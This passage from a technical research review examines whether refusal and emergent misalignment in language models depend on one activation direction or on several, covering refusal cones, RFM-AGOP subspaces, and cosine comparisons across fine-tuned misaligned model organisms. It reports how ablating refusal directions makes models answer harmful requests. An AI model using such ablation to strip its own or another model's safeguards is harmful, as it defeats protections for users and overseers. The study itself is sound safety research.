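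The best evidence for additional dimensions comes from the refusal experiments, which found directions that passed a test of independence, and from Ustaomeroglu and Qu's second set of misalignment features. However, refusal is a different behaviour, and the second set of features appeared only after training under a penalty. For an ordinary model organism, trained without that penalty, the evidence so far is compatible with one dominant direction and a small remainder of unknown origin.

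If a second round returns a new direction, another test can help show whether it is a separate dimension or the result of a poor first estimate. The researcher ablates single directions at many angles within the plane of *d*₁ and *d*₂. If ablating one of them lowers the misalignment rate as much as ablating the whole plane, one dimension is enough to remove the behaviour. There may still be more than one cause, because in the toy case ablating the exact diagonal removed misalignment that either of two directions could produce.

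## Refusal as a cone or subspace of directions

Researchers can generalise the method of ablating single directions at many angles within a plane by searching the residual stream for a region in which every direction, used alone, controls the behaviour. So far they have done this mainly for refusal, where the idea began as a challenge to the claim that a single direction controls it.

### The single-direction claim

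In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they computed the mean-difference direction between harmful and harmless requests. Ablating it reduced refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. The sufficiency count and the removal count were therefore both one.

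Neither count shows that the direction is unique. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by numerical optimisation instead of averaging, in seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Ablating the optimised direction worked about as well as ablating the mean-difference direction. In every model, the two success rates on one benchmark differed by at most about two percentage points.

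The mean-difference direction is one of several that work, and the optimised directions did less damage. Ablating the mean-difference direction lowers scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In Qwen2.5-14B, the score fell from 70.8 to 63.3 after ablating the mean-difference direction and to 67.9 after ablating the optimised one. Across the seven models, the loss was 40% smaller on average with the optimised directions.

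### Why the signs matter

A subspace contains all linear combinations of its basis vectors, while a cone contains only those with non-negative coefficients. As an invented example, suppose a model refuses whenever its activations along two perpendicular basis vectors, *b*₁ and *b*₂, add up to more than 1.5. A harmful request has activations (1, 1), so the model refuses it, and a harmless request has (0, 0). The table shows the effect of steering the harmless request with strength 2 and of ablating each direction on the harmful request.

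| Direction | Harmless request after steering | Refuses? | Harmful request after ablation | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b*₁ | (2, 0) | yes | (0, 1) | no |
| (*b*₁ + *b*₂)/√2 | (1.41, 1.41) | yes | (0, 0) | no |
| (*b*₁ − *b*₂)/√2 | (1.41, −1.41) | no | (1, 1) | yes |
| −*b*₁ | (−2, 0) | no | (0, 1) | no |

The first two directions are in the cone, and steering and ablation both work with them. Both also work with every other direction in the cone, because steering always produces a sum of at least 2 and ablation always leaves a sum of at most 1. The other two directions are in the subspace but not in the cone. Neither intervention works with *b*₁ − *b*₂, because the two effects cancel. Only ablation works with −*b*₁, because ablating a direction is the same operation as ablating its opposite.

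The directions in a subspace cannot all pass the steering test, because a subspace that contains *r* also contains −*r*. If adding *r* makes refusal more likely, adding −*r* should make it less likely. One can ablate a whole subspace and see whether the behaviour disappears, but only a cone can consist entirely of directions that induce the behaviour.

The definition of cone dimension must also require the basis vectors to be perpendicular. Without this condition, any behaviour that responds to steering would have a cone dimension of 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B, the full dimension of its residual stream. If a direction works with some margin, so does every direction at a tiny angle to it, and these neighbours form a thin cone with as many independent directions as the residual stream has. Perpendicular basis vectors force the cone to be wide, so its dimension measures how wide the region of working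 directions is. But the condition can make the count too low, because a region only 60 degrees across contains no two perpendicular directions and so counts as one-dimensional.

### From a definition to a search

Wollschläger and colleagues require a refusal direction to have two properties. The probability of refusal must rise steadily with the strength of steering along the direction. Ablating the direction must make the model answer harmful requests it previously refused, without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. The condition on harmless requests excludes directions that stop refusals only by damaging the model.

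They express each requirement as a penalty and use gradient descent to reduce the total. To find a cone of dimension *N*, they adjust *N* perpendicular vectors together and apply the penalties to these vectors and to random directions between them. The vectors are the edges of the cone, and they tend to fail the requirements before the directions in its interior do.

The search returns *N* vectors for any *N*, even if no working cone of that size exists, so each cone has to be tested. Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 random directions from each cone, ablated each one separately, and had a judge model score the answers to harmful requests. They also tested whether adding sampled directions induced refusal.

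This sample covers the edges poorly when *N* is large. If the directions are spread evenly over the cone, the expected number within 10 degrees of an edge is about 57 of 256 in two dimensions but only 0.4 in five. The worst sampled direction in a high-dimensional cone is therefore probably better than the worst direction in the whole cone.

### Cones of up to five dimensions

Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As the dimension grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect when ablated, and the worst ones became much worse. The paper sets no minimum score that every direction must reach, so five is the largest dimension at which they judged that the cones still worked. A stricter standard could give a smaller number.

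They tested Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and found a faster decline in the smaller ones. They suggest that a wider residual stream (5,120 entries in the largest model, 1,536 in the smallest) leaves room for more distinct refusal directions. Lack of room is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since 1,536 dimensions can easily hold five perpendicular directions. Larger models may have more mechanisms for refusal, or they may tolerate a less accurate direction.

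The refusal cone in Gemma 2 2B seems to have at most four dimensions. At dimension five, the weakest sampled directions became much less effective. Wollschläger and colleagues also sampled several directions from each cone and kept the one that worked best for each harmful request. Success on this measure increased with the cone's dimension up to four and then levelled off. They take this to mean that the model does not support a larger cone, though the search may have failed to find a fifth vector.

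The same experiment included a comparison that ablated one optimised direction, sampled several answers at random, and again kept the best. With few samples, varying the direction worked better than varying the answer, which suggests that different directions work on different requests. With many samples the advantage disappeared, because random variation between answers was enough to match it.

In the Qwen models, adding nearly any direction still induced refusal, even in the larger cones, where ablating many of the directions no longer removed it. The cone dimension for causing refusal is therefore higher than the one for removing it.

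### The same method applied to truth

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a different behaviour, answering yes or no to simple factual statements about, for example, where a city is. They fitted cones of one to five dimensions in five Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models, drew 64 directions from each cone, and measured how often ablating a direction turned a correct answer into an incorrect one.

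Qwen2.5-7B switched its answer 100% of the time at every dimension, and Gemma 2 9B did so at least 97% of the time. The researchers infer that truth has a cone of at least five dimensions in both models. Gemma 2 2B switched 100% of the time at two dimensions, but 54%, 43% and 27% of the time at three, four and five. Small models also support smaller cones for refusal.

However, the test is easier to pass than the one for refusal. The model could reply only "yes" or "no", and the search used true statements for ablation, so any disturbance that makes "no" more likely counts as a success. The researchers do penalise changes to the model's answers on unrelated instructions, which rules out the crudest disturbances.

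The results for Qwen2.5-3B also cast doubt on the search. Its switching rate was 99% with one direction, 45% with two dimensions, 67% with three, 79% with four and 65% with five. A four-dimensional cone contains many two-dimensional ones, so if the larger cone works 79% of the time, there is probably a better two-dimensional cone than the one the search found. In Yu and colleagues' results, no model did better with a larger cone than with a single direction, although they conclude that more dimensions generally improve the intervention.

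### How one direction can support a five-dimensional cone

A cone of several dimensions does not require several mechanisms. Suppose refusal depends only on the activation along one direction *d*, and take *N* perpendicular unit vectors arranged evenly around it, so that

*d* = (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*_N)/√*N*.

Each *b*ᵢ has a cosine similarity of 1/√*N* with *d*. A unit vector inside the cone has the form λ₁*b*₁ + … + λ_N *b*_N, with non-negative coefficients whose squares add up to 1. Its cosine similarity with *d* is (λ₁ + … + λ_N)/√*N*. Because the coefficients are non-negative, their sum is at least 1, so every direction in the cone has a cosine similarity of at least 1/√*N* with *d*.

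Steering along any of these directions adds activation along *d*, and the edges add the least. An edge is 71% as effective as *d* for *N* = 2, 50% for *N* = 4, and 45% for *N* = 5. The edges are weaker than *d*, and weaken further as the dimension grows, because the squared cosines of perpendicular unit vectors with *d* add up to at most 1. So if the model starts refusing at 45% of the usual push, a single refusal direction has a cone of steering directions with five dimensions and no more.

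Ablation requires closer alignment with *d* than steering does. If the activation lies entirely along *d*, ablating a direction removes a share equal to the squared cosine between that direction and *d*, which is only 20% for an edge of the five-dimensional cone. A single refusal direction would therefore support larger cones for steering than for ablation, as Wollschläger and colleagues found in the Qwen models.

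Their ablation results are stronger evidence for several mechanisms, but a direction found by gradient descent can exceed the 20% limit. Suppose a harmful request has an activation of 1 along *d* and 2 along a perpendicular direction *m* that is active on all text. Let *r* = (*d* + 2*m*)/√5, which also has a cosine of 0.45 with *d*. The activation along *r* is 2.24, so ablating *r* removes 2.24 × 0.45 = 1 along *d*, which is all of it. The same ablation moves a harmless request from 0 to −0.8 along *d*, which doesn't cause any refusals. The penalty on changed harmless answers would detect this only if the model's answers depend on *m*.

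*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) calls two steering vectors observationally equivalent if they lead to the same outputs on every prompt at every strength. To a first approximation, a small change *v* to the residual stream changes the output by *Jv*, where *J* is a matrix of sensitivities. If *Jn* = 0 for some vector *n*, then *v* and *v* + *n* have the same effect. For example, if *d* = (1, 0) and *n* = (0, 1), then *d* + *n* = (1, 1) and *d* − *n* = (1, −1) are perpendicular but equivalent. Two perpendicular steering vectors that both work may therefore be the same direction plus different amounts of a vector that doesn't affect the output.

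Experiments on different kinds of refusal fit this account, at least for steering. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for several kinds of refusal and found that adding any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. They describe this as a shared one-dimensional control knob. The directions also affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for clarification, but a cone test that only scores whether the model refuses would not detect these differences.

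There is also evidence that refusal involves more than one direction. Different directions from the Gemma 2 2B cone seemed to work on different requests, and the search for representationally independent directions found several that still worked after excluding most interactions with the mean-difference direction. Neither result shows how many of a cone's dimensions correspond to separate mechanisms, because a cone's dimension is the number of perpendicular directions researchers can make work under a given tolerance, which may well exceed the number the model uses.

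The dimension may also be smaller than the number of mechanisms. The shared target answers may have kept the search from finding some of them, and Wollschläger and colleagues cannot rule out other regions that mediate refusal. The dimension is therefore not a strict upper or lower bound.

### Refusal subspaces from a classifier's gradients

Fitting a cone takes hours of optimisation through the whole model. The method in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) finds a subspace in seconds from recorded activations. RFM is the recursive feature machine, a classifier that learns which directions in its input matter, and AGOP is the average gradient outer product, the matrix it learns them from.

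The method trains a non-linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests using the residual stream at the last token. At each request *i*, the gradient *g*ᵢ points in the direction in which a small change in the activation would alter the classifier's output most. The method then computes

*M* = (1/*n*)(*g*₁*g*₁ᵀ + … + *g*ₙ*g*ₙᵀ),

uses *M* to redefine the distance between activations, retrains the classifier with that distance, and repeats. The eigenvectors of the final *M* with the largest eigenvalues are the directions to which the classifier is most sensitive, and they span the refusal subspace.

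Suppose two requests have gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), which is a single direction. But the average of their outer products, *M*, is a matrix with 9 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it keeps the second direction, with a smaller eigenvalue. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so its *M* has rank one and gives only one direction. Unlike principal components, the eigenvectors of *M* exclude directions along which the data varies a lot but that don't help distinguish the two groups.

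Winninger removed one, three or five directions at once from five Qwen models and measured the share of harmful requests that each edited model answered with harmful information. The baselines were the mean-difference direction and a reimplementation of cone optimisation.

| Model | Unedited | Mean difference (1 direction) | Cone optimisation (1 / 3 / 5) | RFM-AGOP (1 / 3 / 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
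| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 65% | 67 / 72 / 72% | 77 / 75 / 96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 80% | 76 / 78 / 79% | 73 / 72 / 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 51% | 52 / 56 / 56% | 52 / 83 / 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 7% | 23 / 28 / 34% | 20 / 62 / 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 6% | not run | 6 / 17 / 19% |

With one direction, the methods perform similarly, except that the mean-difference direction does poorly on Qwen3-8B. RFM-AGOP gains much more than the other methods from additional directions. On Qwen3-8B, no method exceeded 23% with one direction, and RFM-AGOP needed three to exceed 50%. The single-direction account therefore fits the smaller models in this set much better than the larger ones.

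Winninger suggests that larger models encode refusal in higher-dimensional subspaces, but the result for the 14-billion-parameter model does not establish this. The model still refused most requests with five directions removed, so its refusal subspace might have more than five dimensions, or the method might have found the wrong directions. The model also lost general ability after the edit, which Winninger could not explain.

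The comparison with cone optimisation should carry little weight, because Winninger ran the search on compressed versions of the models with their reasoning turned off. The search also seems, from its description, to have scored the ablation of the whole basis, whereas Wollschläger and colleagues scored single directions drawn from the cone. The number of directions in the table is therefore closer to a count of directions removed than to a cone dimension.

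As a control, Winninger ablated up to ten random directions. This left refusal rates unchanged in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, but in the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, it raised the share of harmful requests answered from 22% to 45%. In a second control, ablating all the eigenvectors except the first was much less effective than including it, so the later directions add to the effect of the first but do not replace it.

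When used for steering in Qwen3-8B, however, only the first eigenvector clearly induced refusal. The second induced refusal on some requests but soon made the model produce nonsense. The third and fourth had no meaningful effect, and the fifth had no effect at all. By the two-part definition, these five eigenvectors are therefore not the edges of a refusal cone.

Their subspace may still contain a cone. If steering depends on *d* alone, the plane spanned by *d* and a perpendicular direction *n* contains a cone with edges (*d* + *n*)/√2 and (*d* − *n*)/√2, and both edges induce refusal at 71% of the strength of *d*. An eigenvector method would probably return *d* and *n*, and *n* has no effect. Whether the plane passes the steering test therefore depends on which basis the researcher tries. Sampling mixtures of the eigenvectors, as in the cone experiments, would help show whether the subspace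 contains a cone.

The classifier may also be learning something other than refusal. It separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and Winninger cites work showing that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The training requests were in English, French, Chinese and Japanese, a mixture Winninger chose partly because its activations span a larger subspace. Some of the later directions could therefore reflect how the model recognises harm in particular languages.

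Winninger lists other limits, including sensitivity to the method's settings, the almost exclusive use of one model family, and an unclear relation between eigenvalues and the effect of each direction. Winninger considers the measurement of refusal the most serious limit. The two judge models agreed on 84% of answers. A model may also agree to help and then give useless instructions, and even human graders find such answers hard to classify.

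### What a cone for emergent misalignment would need

No published study appears to have fitted a cone to emergent misalignment. The closest work is Nadaf's persona subspace. At the highest strength, steering the original model with a vector from this subspace produced more misalignment than the model organism showed. But Nadaf did not test whether every non-negative mixture of the basis vectors produces misalignment, as a cone requires.

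A search for a cone of misalignment directions would need two models. Researchers can test both adding and ablating a refusal direction in a single chat model, because it refuses some requests and answers others. For misalignment, they would add each direction to the original, aligned model and ablate it in the misaligned fine-tuned model.

The requirement that the effect rise steadily with steering strength would need to apply only up to a maximum strength. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* found that misalignment in Qwen3.5-27B peaked at a moderate strength and that stronger steering made the text degenerate. Without this limit, the test would reject directions that work.

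The search also needs a measure of misalignment that gradient descent can optimize. Wollschläger and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with a judge model's score as the reward, which would suit answers that become harmful only after several sentences. The log-probability comparison that Nadaf used for weight edits would take less compute. Any cone found this way would still need testing on answers the model writes freely.

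This testing would require many samples, because a steered model may give misaligned answers only a quarter of the time, whereas refusal is close to all or nothing in many models. With 400 answers per direction, a rate of 25% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and testing 256 directions would require 102,400 judged answers for each cone. Even if all 256 directions were equally effective, the lowest measured rate would be about six points below the average by chance. A claim that the weakest direction in a cone fails would have to account for this gap.

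Researchers would also have to decide which behavior ablation should leave unchanged. Ablating a refusal direction should not affect answers to harmless requests. For a model trained on bad medical advice, researchers could either require its medical answers to stay the same or allow them to change. Requiring them to stay the same would restrict the search to directions that carry only the broad misalignment, if such directions exist.

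The most useful control would be a model organism with a single rank-1 adapter, which writes along one known direction. If the search found a cone of three or four dimensions at the layer where the adapter writes, the extra dimensions could not come from fine-tuning, which wrote only one direction there. They would reflect either the test's tolerance or the number of routes through the later layers that lead to the same behaviour. Researchers could not subtract either effect from the count for an ordinary organism, but they would know that a similar cone in such an organism is not evidence of additional misalignment directions.

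For a cone in an ordinary organism, researchers could also measure the cosine between each edge and the mean-difference direction. Values near 1/√*N* for all *N* edges would suggest that the edges work through that one direction. A more direct test would be to ablate the mean-difference direction and then steer along each edge again, since an edge that works only through that direction would lose its effect.

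## How the count changes with training data, behaviour and layer

Each count so far describes one model. A developer who wants to monitor or remove emergent misalignment doesn't know in advance which data will cause it, so it also matters whether organisms trained on different data use the same direction. If one organism needs only the direction *d*₁ and another only *d*₂, each has a count of one, but covering both takes two dimensions unless the directions are the same.

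Counting the dimensions of the joint span is not very informative, because *n* directions that differ at all will usually span *n* dimensions. The participation ratio works better. If every two of the *n* directions have a cosine similarity of *c*, and the average is not subtracted, it simplifies to

PR = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*²).

Three directions with pairwise cosines of 0.8 have an effective dimension of about 1.3. The effective dimension is 2 if the cosines are 0.5 and 3 if they are 0.

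The cosine also determines how well an ablation transfers between organisms. By the earlier rule, ablation leaves a share 1 − *c*² of the activation, so ablating another organism's direction at a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36%. If three organisms' directions have pairwise cosines of 0.8, their average has a cosine of 0.93 with each of them, so ablating that single direction leaves only 13% in each organism.

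### The claim that organisms converge

Soligo and colleagues found similar misalignment directions in different model organisms and called the direction convergent. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8. If three organisms' directions all have pairwise cosines of 0.8 or more, their effective dimension is at most 1.3.

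Nadaf measured agreement between three published organisms, fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on medical, financial and sports advice, using the shift that each adapter causes in the residual stream rather than the contrast between misaligned and aligned answers. Nadaf removed a component common to the shifts and computed an index of how much of the remainder the organisms share. The index was 0.90, ranging from 0.84 to 0.94 across 24 layers. Random adapters matched to the organisms scored 0.11. This is a better reference than the 0.014 expected by chance, because removing a common component from only three shifts leaves some correlation even when the adapters share nothing.

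As with the weight updates, there is no comparison with adapters trained on good advice, so misalignment may be only part of the reason the three organisms moved alike.

Nadaf also tested whether the sharing affects behaviour, using the same log-probability margin between fixed answers as for the weight edits. Training on financial advice raised this margin on medical questions by 51 nats (units of natural-log probability), and training on medical advice raised it on financial questions by 11. Nadaf excluded the sports organism because it had too few questions from its own subject. Transfer in both directions is consistent with a shared mechanism, but the test covered only one pair of subjects, and the nearly fivefold difference between the two directions is unexplained.

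Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects. The log-probability of misaligned answers rose by 128 nats, compared with 116 when Nadaf added together four separately trained adapters and 115 after training on a benign mixture. Nadaf interprets the surplus of about 13 nats as an interaction between subjects that share a structure. But the added adapters had a larger effect than the mixture on the full margin, which also takes the aligned answers into account. The judged misalignment rate of the mixture (26.9%) was also not reliably higher than the average for single subjects (15.4%), so the evidence for a shared structure is weak.

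### Organisms trained on code

Li and colleagues tested the convergence claim on models fine-tuned on data that did not look like advice. They used the insecure-code dataset and rewrote other datasets as code without changing the content. For example, a question about eligibility to donate blood became a request to complete a function, and the bad advice became the function's output. They computed mean-difference directions at every layer of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

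| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine | Range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
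| Qwen | medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The two Olmo organisms trained on advice have an effective dimension of 1.3, close to what the convergence claim predicts. Adding the insecure-code organism raises it to 2.1.

These cosines may understate the similarity. Li and colleagues trained their main organisms with full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning on insecure code hardly misaligned the Qwen model that Drake and Eberstadt used. If Olmo behaves similarly, the insecure-code direction was estimated from few misaligned answers, and noise in that estimate would pull its cosines towards zero.

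Li and colleagues also ablated the two kinds of direction. Of the answers their Olmo organism trained on bad medical advice gave to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 4.48% were misaligned and coherent. Ablating the organism's own direction at layer 32 lowered this to 1.30%. Ablating the direction from the insecure-code organism raised it to 15.28%.

A cosine near zero would explain why the second ablation failed to reduce misalignment, but not why it tripled the rate. The ablation may have damaged something that keeps the model aligned. Alternatively, the ablated direction, *c*, may not be exactly perpendicular to the medical organism's direction, *m*, so that ablating it changes the activation along *m* by −(*h* · *c*)(*c* · *m*), as before. If *c* · *m* is −0.04 and the activation along *c* is 50, the activation along *m* rises by 2. A slightly negative cosine can therefore increase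 misalignment if the residual stream has a large component along *c* on all text.

The comparison doesn't include a random direction, so it is unclear how much ablating an arbitrary direction at that layer would have changed the rate. Drake and Eberstadt ablated a code-derived direction from their medical organism, but this didn't remove the misalignment. Both experiments are evidence against a universal direction, but only the one on Olmo suggests that ablating the wrong direction is harmful.

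### Whitening

A high cosine can also overstate what two directions have in common. The residual stream varies much more along some directions than others, and two estimates that both pick up a high-variance direction will look similar even if they disagree about everything else. Whitening corrects for this by expressing each vector in terms of the principal components and dividing each coordinate by the standard deviation along that component. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the whitened cosine is

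(*d*₁ᵀΣ⁻¹*d*₂) / √((*d*₁ᵀΣ⁻¹*d*₁)(*d*₂ᵀΣ⁻¹*d*₂)).

For example, suppose the residual stream has two coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and two organisms have mean differences of (10, 1) and (10, −1). The raw cosine is 99/101, or 0.98. After whitening, the vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine is 0.

The relevant number depends on which coordinate affects the model's behaviour. Ablating the first organism's direction from an activation of (10, −1) leaves about (0.2, −2.0). If the second organism's misalignment depends on the first coordinate, the ablation removes it almost entirely. If it depends on the second coordinate being negative, the ablation roughly doubles the size of that coordinate, despite the raw cosine of 0.98.

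Drake and Eberstadt compared the misalignment direction from an organism built on the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with the direction from one built on its instruction-tuned version. The cosine between them was about 0.80 before whitening and 0.31 after. Both organisms were trained on the same kind of data, so this suggests that instruction tuning alone can change the direction or the space around it.

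They then compared model organisms trained on insecure code, medical advice, financial advice and sports advice. All six pairwise whitened cosines were positive and above the level for a direction unrelated to misalignment, but most were small.

| Pair | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|
| Code and medical | 0.27 |
| Medical and financial | 0.12 |
| Code and sports | 0.11 |
| Medical and sports | 0.10 |
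| Financial and sports | 0.04 |
| Code and financial | 0.03 |

The effective dimension of these four directions is 3.8, close to the maximum of four. Retraining the code organism on the same data with different random seeds gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 to one another. Drake and Eberstadt treat that range as the upper limit for cosines between datasets, and the cosines in the table are far below it.

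Whitening has a large effect on some pairs. It reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57, which would give the pair an effective dimension of 1.5, to 0.04. Dividing by a very small standard deviation magnifies noise, so researchers usually add a constant to every variance. When Drake and Eberstadt varied this constant tenfold, the code–medical cosine stayed between 0.27 and 0.29.

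They conclude that misalignment is a partly shared subspace in which each dataset uses a largely distinct direction. The whitened cosines support this description of the representations, but they are weaker evidence about interventions, because steering and ablation act on the raw residual stream. An ablation experiment for every pair of organisms would be more informative than either cosine.

### Does the advice format explain the disagreement?

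Most of the evidence for convergence comes from organisms trained on advice. Li and colleagues found low cosine similarities mainly when one of the organisms was trained on code, so the shared advice format might explain much of the apparent convergence.

The format of the training data affects how misaligned a model becomes. Across the models and datasets that Li and colleagues tested, training on content written as code gave misalignment rates 52.5% lower on average than training on the same content written as advice. The measured misalignment rate also depends on the evaluation format. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a model on insecure code, using plain text without chat markers. It gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time in that format and 2.1% of the time in its usual chat format.

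Li and colleagues explain these effects by a prompt's distance from the training data. For each of 822 prompts from real chats, they measured how far the original model's activation was from the average activation on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, closer prompts received more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 organisms, compared with −0.07 in the original models. They averaged the scores within bins of up to 20 prompts before computing the correlations, so the relationship for individual prompts is probably weaker.

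This also suggests why organisms trained on advice might have similar directions. They tend to give misaligned answers to the same kind of open-ended question, and their mean-difference directions may partly reflect what those questions have in common.

Computing every organism's direction from the same answers removes this problem but creates another, because differences between the answers then contribute to every direction. Haseeb and Tahir did this for three organisms, using 50 pairs of answers all written by the medical organism.

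Format cannot be the whole explanation, though, and content seems to matter as well. If only format mattered, advice recast as code would be no more similar to the original advice than other code is. In Qwen, however, medical advice recast as code had a cosine of 0.46 with the original, while aesthetic preferences recast as code had −0.12. Li and colleagues do not give the cosine between the two organisms trained on recast code, which would help show how much similarity the code format produces by itself.

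Drake and Eberstadt found that data format, fine-tuning method and how openly harmful the data looks did not predict which directions were most similar. The highest whitened cosine was between code and medical advice, which differ in format, while financial and sports advice, which share a format, had one of the lowest. The code direction came from a LoRA organism and the other three from full fine-tuning, so a shared method doesn't explain the similarity between code and medical advice. An independent rating of how openly harmful the data looks put financial advice closest to medical advice, but the medical direction was more similar to the code direction.

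Hunter gives another counterexample in an unreviewed LessWrong draft that compares six organisms built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The steering vectors of two medical organisms, trained independently by different groups, had a cosine of 0.85, and those of the financial and sports organisms had a cosine of 0.75. Cosines between vectors from different pairs were near zero or negative, although all four organisms were trained on advice. The draft calls for caution because Hunter describes a dominant shared component in one passage and rejects any shared core in another.

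Nadaf used the same three subjects as Hunter but a Qwen model, so the base model could explain the difference between their results. But one study also compared steering vectors, while the other compared shifts caused by adapters. Nadaf's index of 0.90 and Drake and Eberstadt's raw cosine of 0.57 for financial and sports advice both come from Qwen models, but the studies used different model sizes and fine-tuning methods, and the two measures are defined differently. To separate these possible causes, researchers would need to fine-tune the same base model on each subject in each format and measure all the directions the same way.

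### Eleven kinds of refusal

Directions can also differ between behaviours within a single model, and researchers have examined this most closely for refusal. Joad and colleagues divided refusal into 11 categories and studied them in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat. Some categories concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others cover requests that are incomplete, that exceed the model's abilities, or that treat the model as a person. One covers harmless requests that models refuse by mistake.

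Each category's mean-difference direction came from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the cosines between the categories' directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety categories resembled one another more than they resembled the categories for missing information or missing abilities. Most of the directions share the same pool of harmless prompts, and subtracting its average probably makes them look more alike than they are.

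If every pair of the 11 directions had a cosine of 0.5, their effective dimension would be 11/3.5, or about 3. That is between the single direction Arditi and colleagues found and the 11 you would get by counting categories.

The similar effects under steering, described earlier, were clearest in Gemma. At the reported strength, adding any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones, up from 50% of each on a test set balanced to give that starting point. All directions will look the same once a model refuses nearly everything, so these results cannot rule out differences at lower strengths. The effects were also less similar in the other models. The direction for incomplete requests led Llama to refuse 65% of harmful requests and 70% of harmless ones, and had no clear effect in Qwen, where the rates were 50% and 47%.

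Ablating the general safety direction suppressed refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused about 30 to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. Joad and colleagues then computed one direction from prompts drawn evenly from all 11 categories and ablated it. The table shows the share of previously refused prompts that the models no longer refused.

| Ablated direction | Qwen-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
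|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Best single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixture of all categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Because the mixed direction is a single direction, most of these refusals have a removal count of one if the researcher estimates the direction from a broad enough set of prompts. A researcher who started from safety prompts would need to remove several directions. The geometry partly explains this. If the categories' directions have pairwise cosines of 0.5, the average of 11 of them has a cosine of 0.74 with each, so ablating the average leaves 45% of the activation along each category's direction, while ablating another category's direction leaves 75%.

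Joad and colleagues also examined the categories with a sparse autoencoder. They found a small set of features common to all the categories and many that appear in only one or a few. The common features can explain why steering has a uniform effect, while the others correspond to particular styles, such as a legal disclaimer or a short statement of confusion.

### Other behaviours

The misalignment rate also combines very different behaviours, since one judge score covers deception, threats and praise for dictators. A mean-difference direction averages over all of them, so it is more comparable to the mixed refusal direction than to a direction for any one category. Ablating it could remove most misaligned answers even if each type of answer had its own direction. Researchers could test this by sorting a model organism's misaligned answers by type, computing a direction for each type and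 repeating the comparison of cosines and ablations.

Different training data may produce different kinds of misbehaviour through different features. Hunter reports that in Wang and colleagues' sparse autoencoder study, models trained on obviously wrong advice activated features related to sarcasm, while models trained on subtly wrong advice activated one related to understatement. These features may affect how the misaligned answers sound without being necessary for misalignment.

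Hunter also fine-tuned a model on helpful answers full of profanity. It became verbally aggressive but stayed largely helpful. Averaging its steering vector with that of a model trained on malicious data gave a vector at 100 degrees to the average of the two medical vectors, so the two groups are nearly perpendicular.

In steering experiments, vectors from the profanity and malicious organisms were 57 to 64% effective at raising misalignment in the advice organisms, while vectors from the advice organisms were only 12 to 15% effective in the other direction. Hunter suggests that training on style produces a more general form of misalignment. But the vectors, though equal in length, were tested on different organisms, and the advice organisms may simply be easier to steer. Testing all the vectors on the original model would avoid that problem.

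There is less comparable evidence for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Joad and colleagues cite Rimsky and colleagues (2024) as showing that sycophancy and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) each correspond to a linear direction. This establishes that one direction can influence sycophancy but, as the refusal results show, not that flattery, agreement with false claims and reluctance to criticise all use it. Deception raises the same issue, because an invented fact and a concealed motive may have little in common inside the model.

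### A scan across layers

All these comparisons also depend on the layer. Haseeb and Tahir scanned all 36 layers of their three advice organisms, which they built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. At each layer, they measured the cosine between the residual stream at the last prompt token and the organism's misalignment direction, then subtracted the same cosine for the original model. This difference, the gap, measures how far fine-tuning has turned the activation towards misalignment before the model writes its answer.

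| Layer | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.056 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| 22 | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.061 |
| 23 | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.073 |
| 25 | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| 27 | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.066 |

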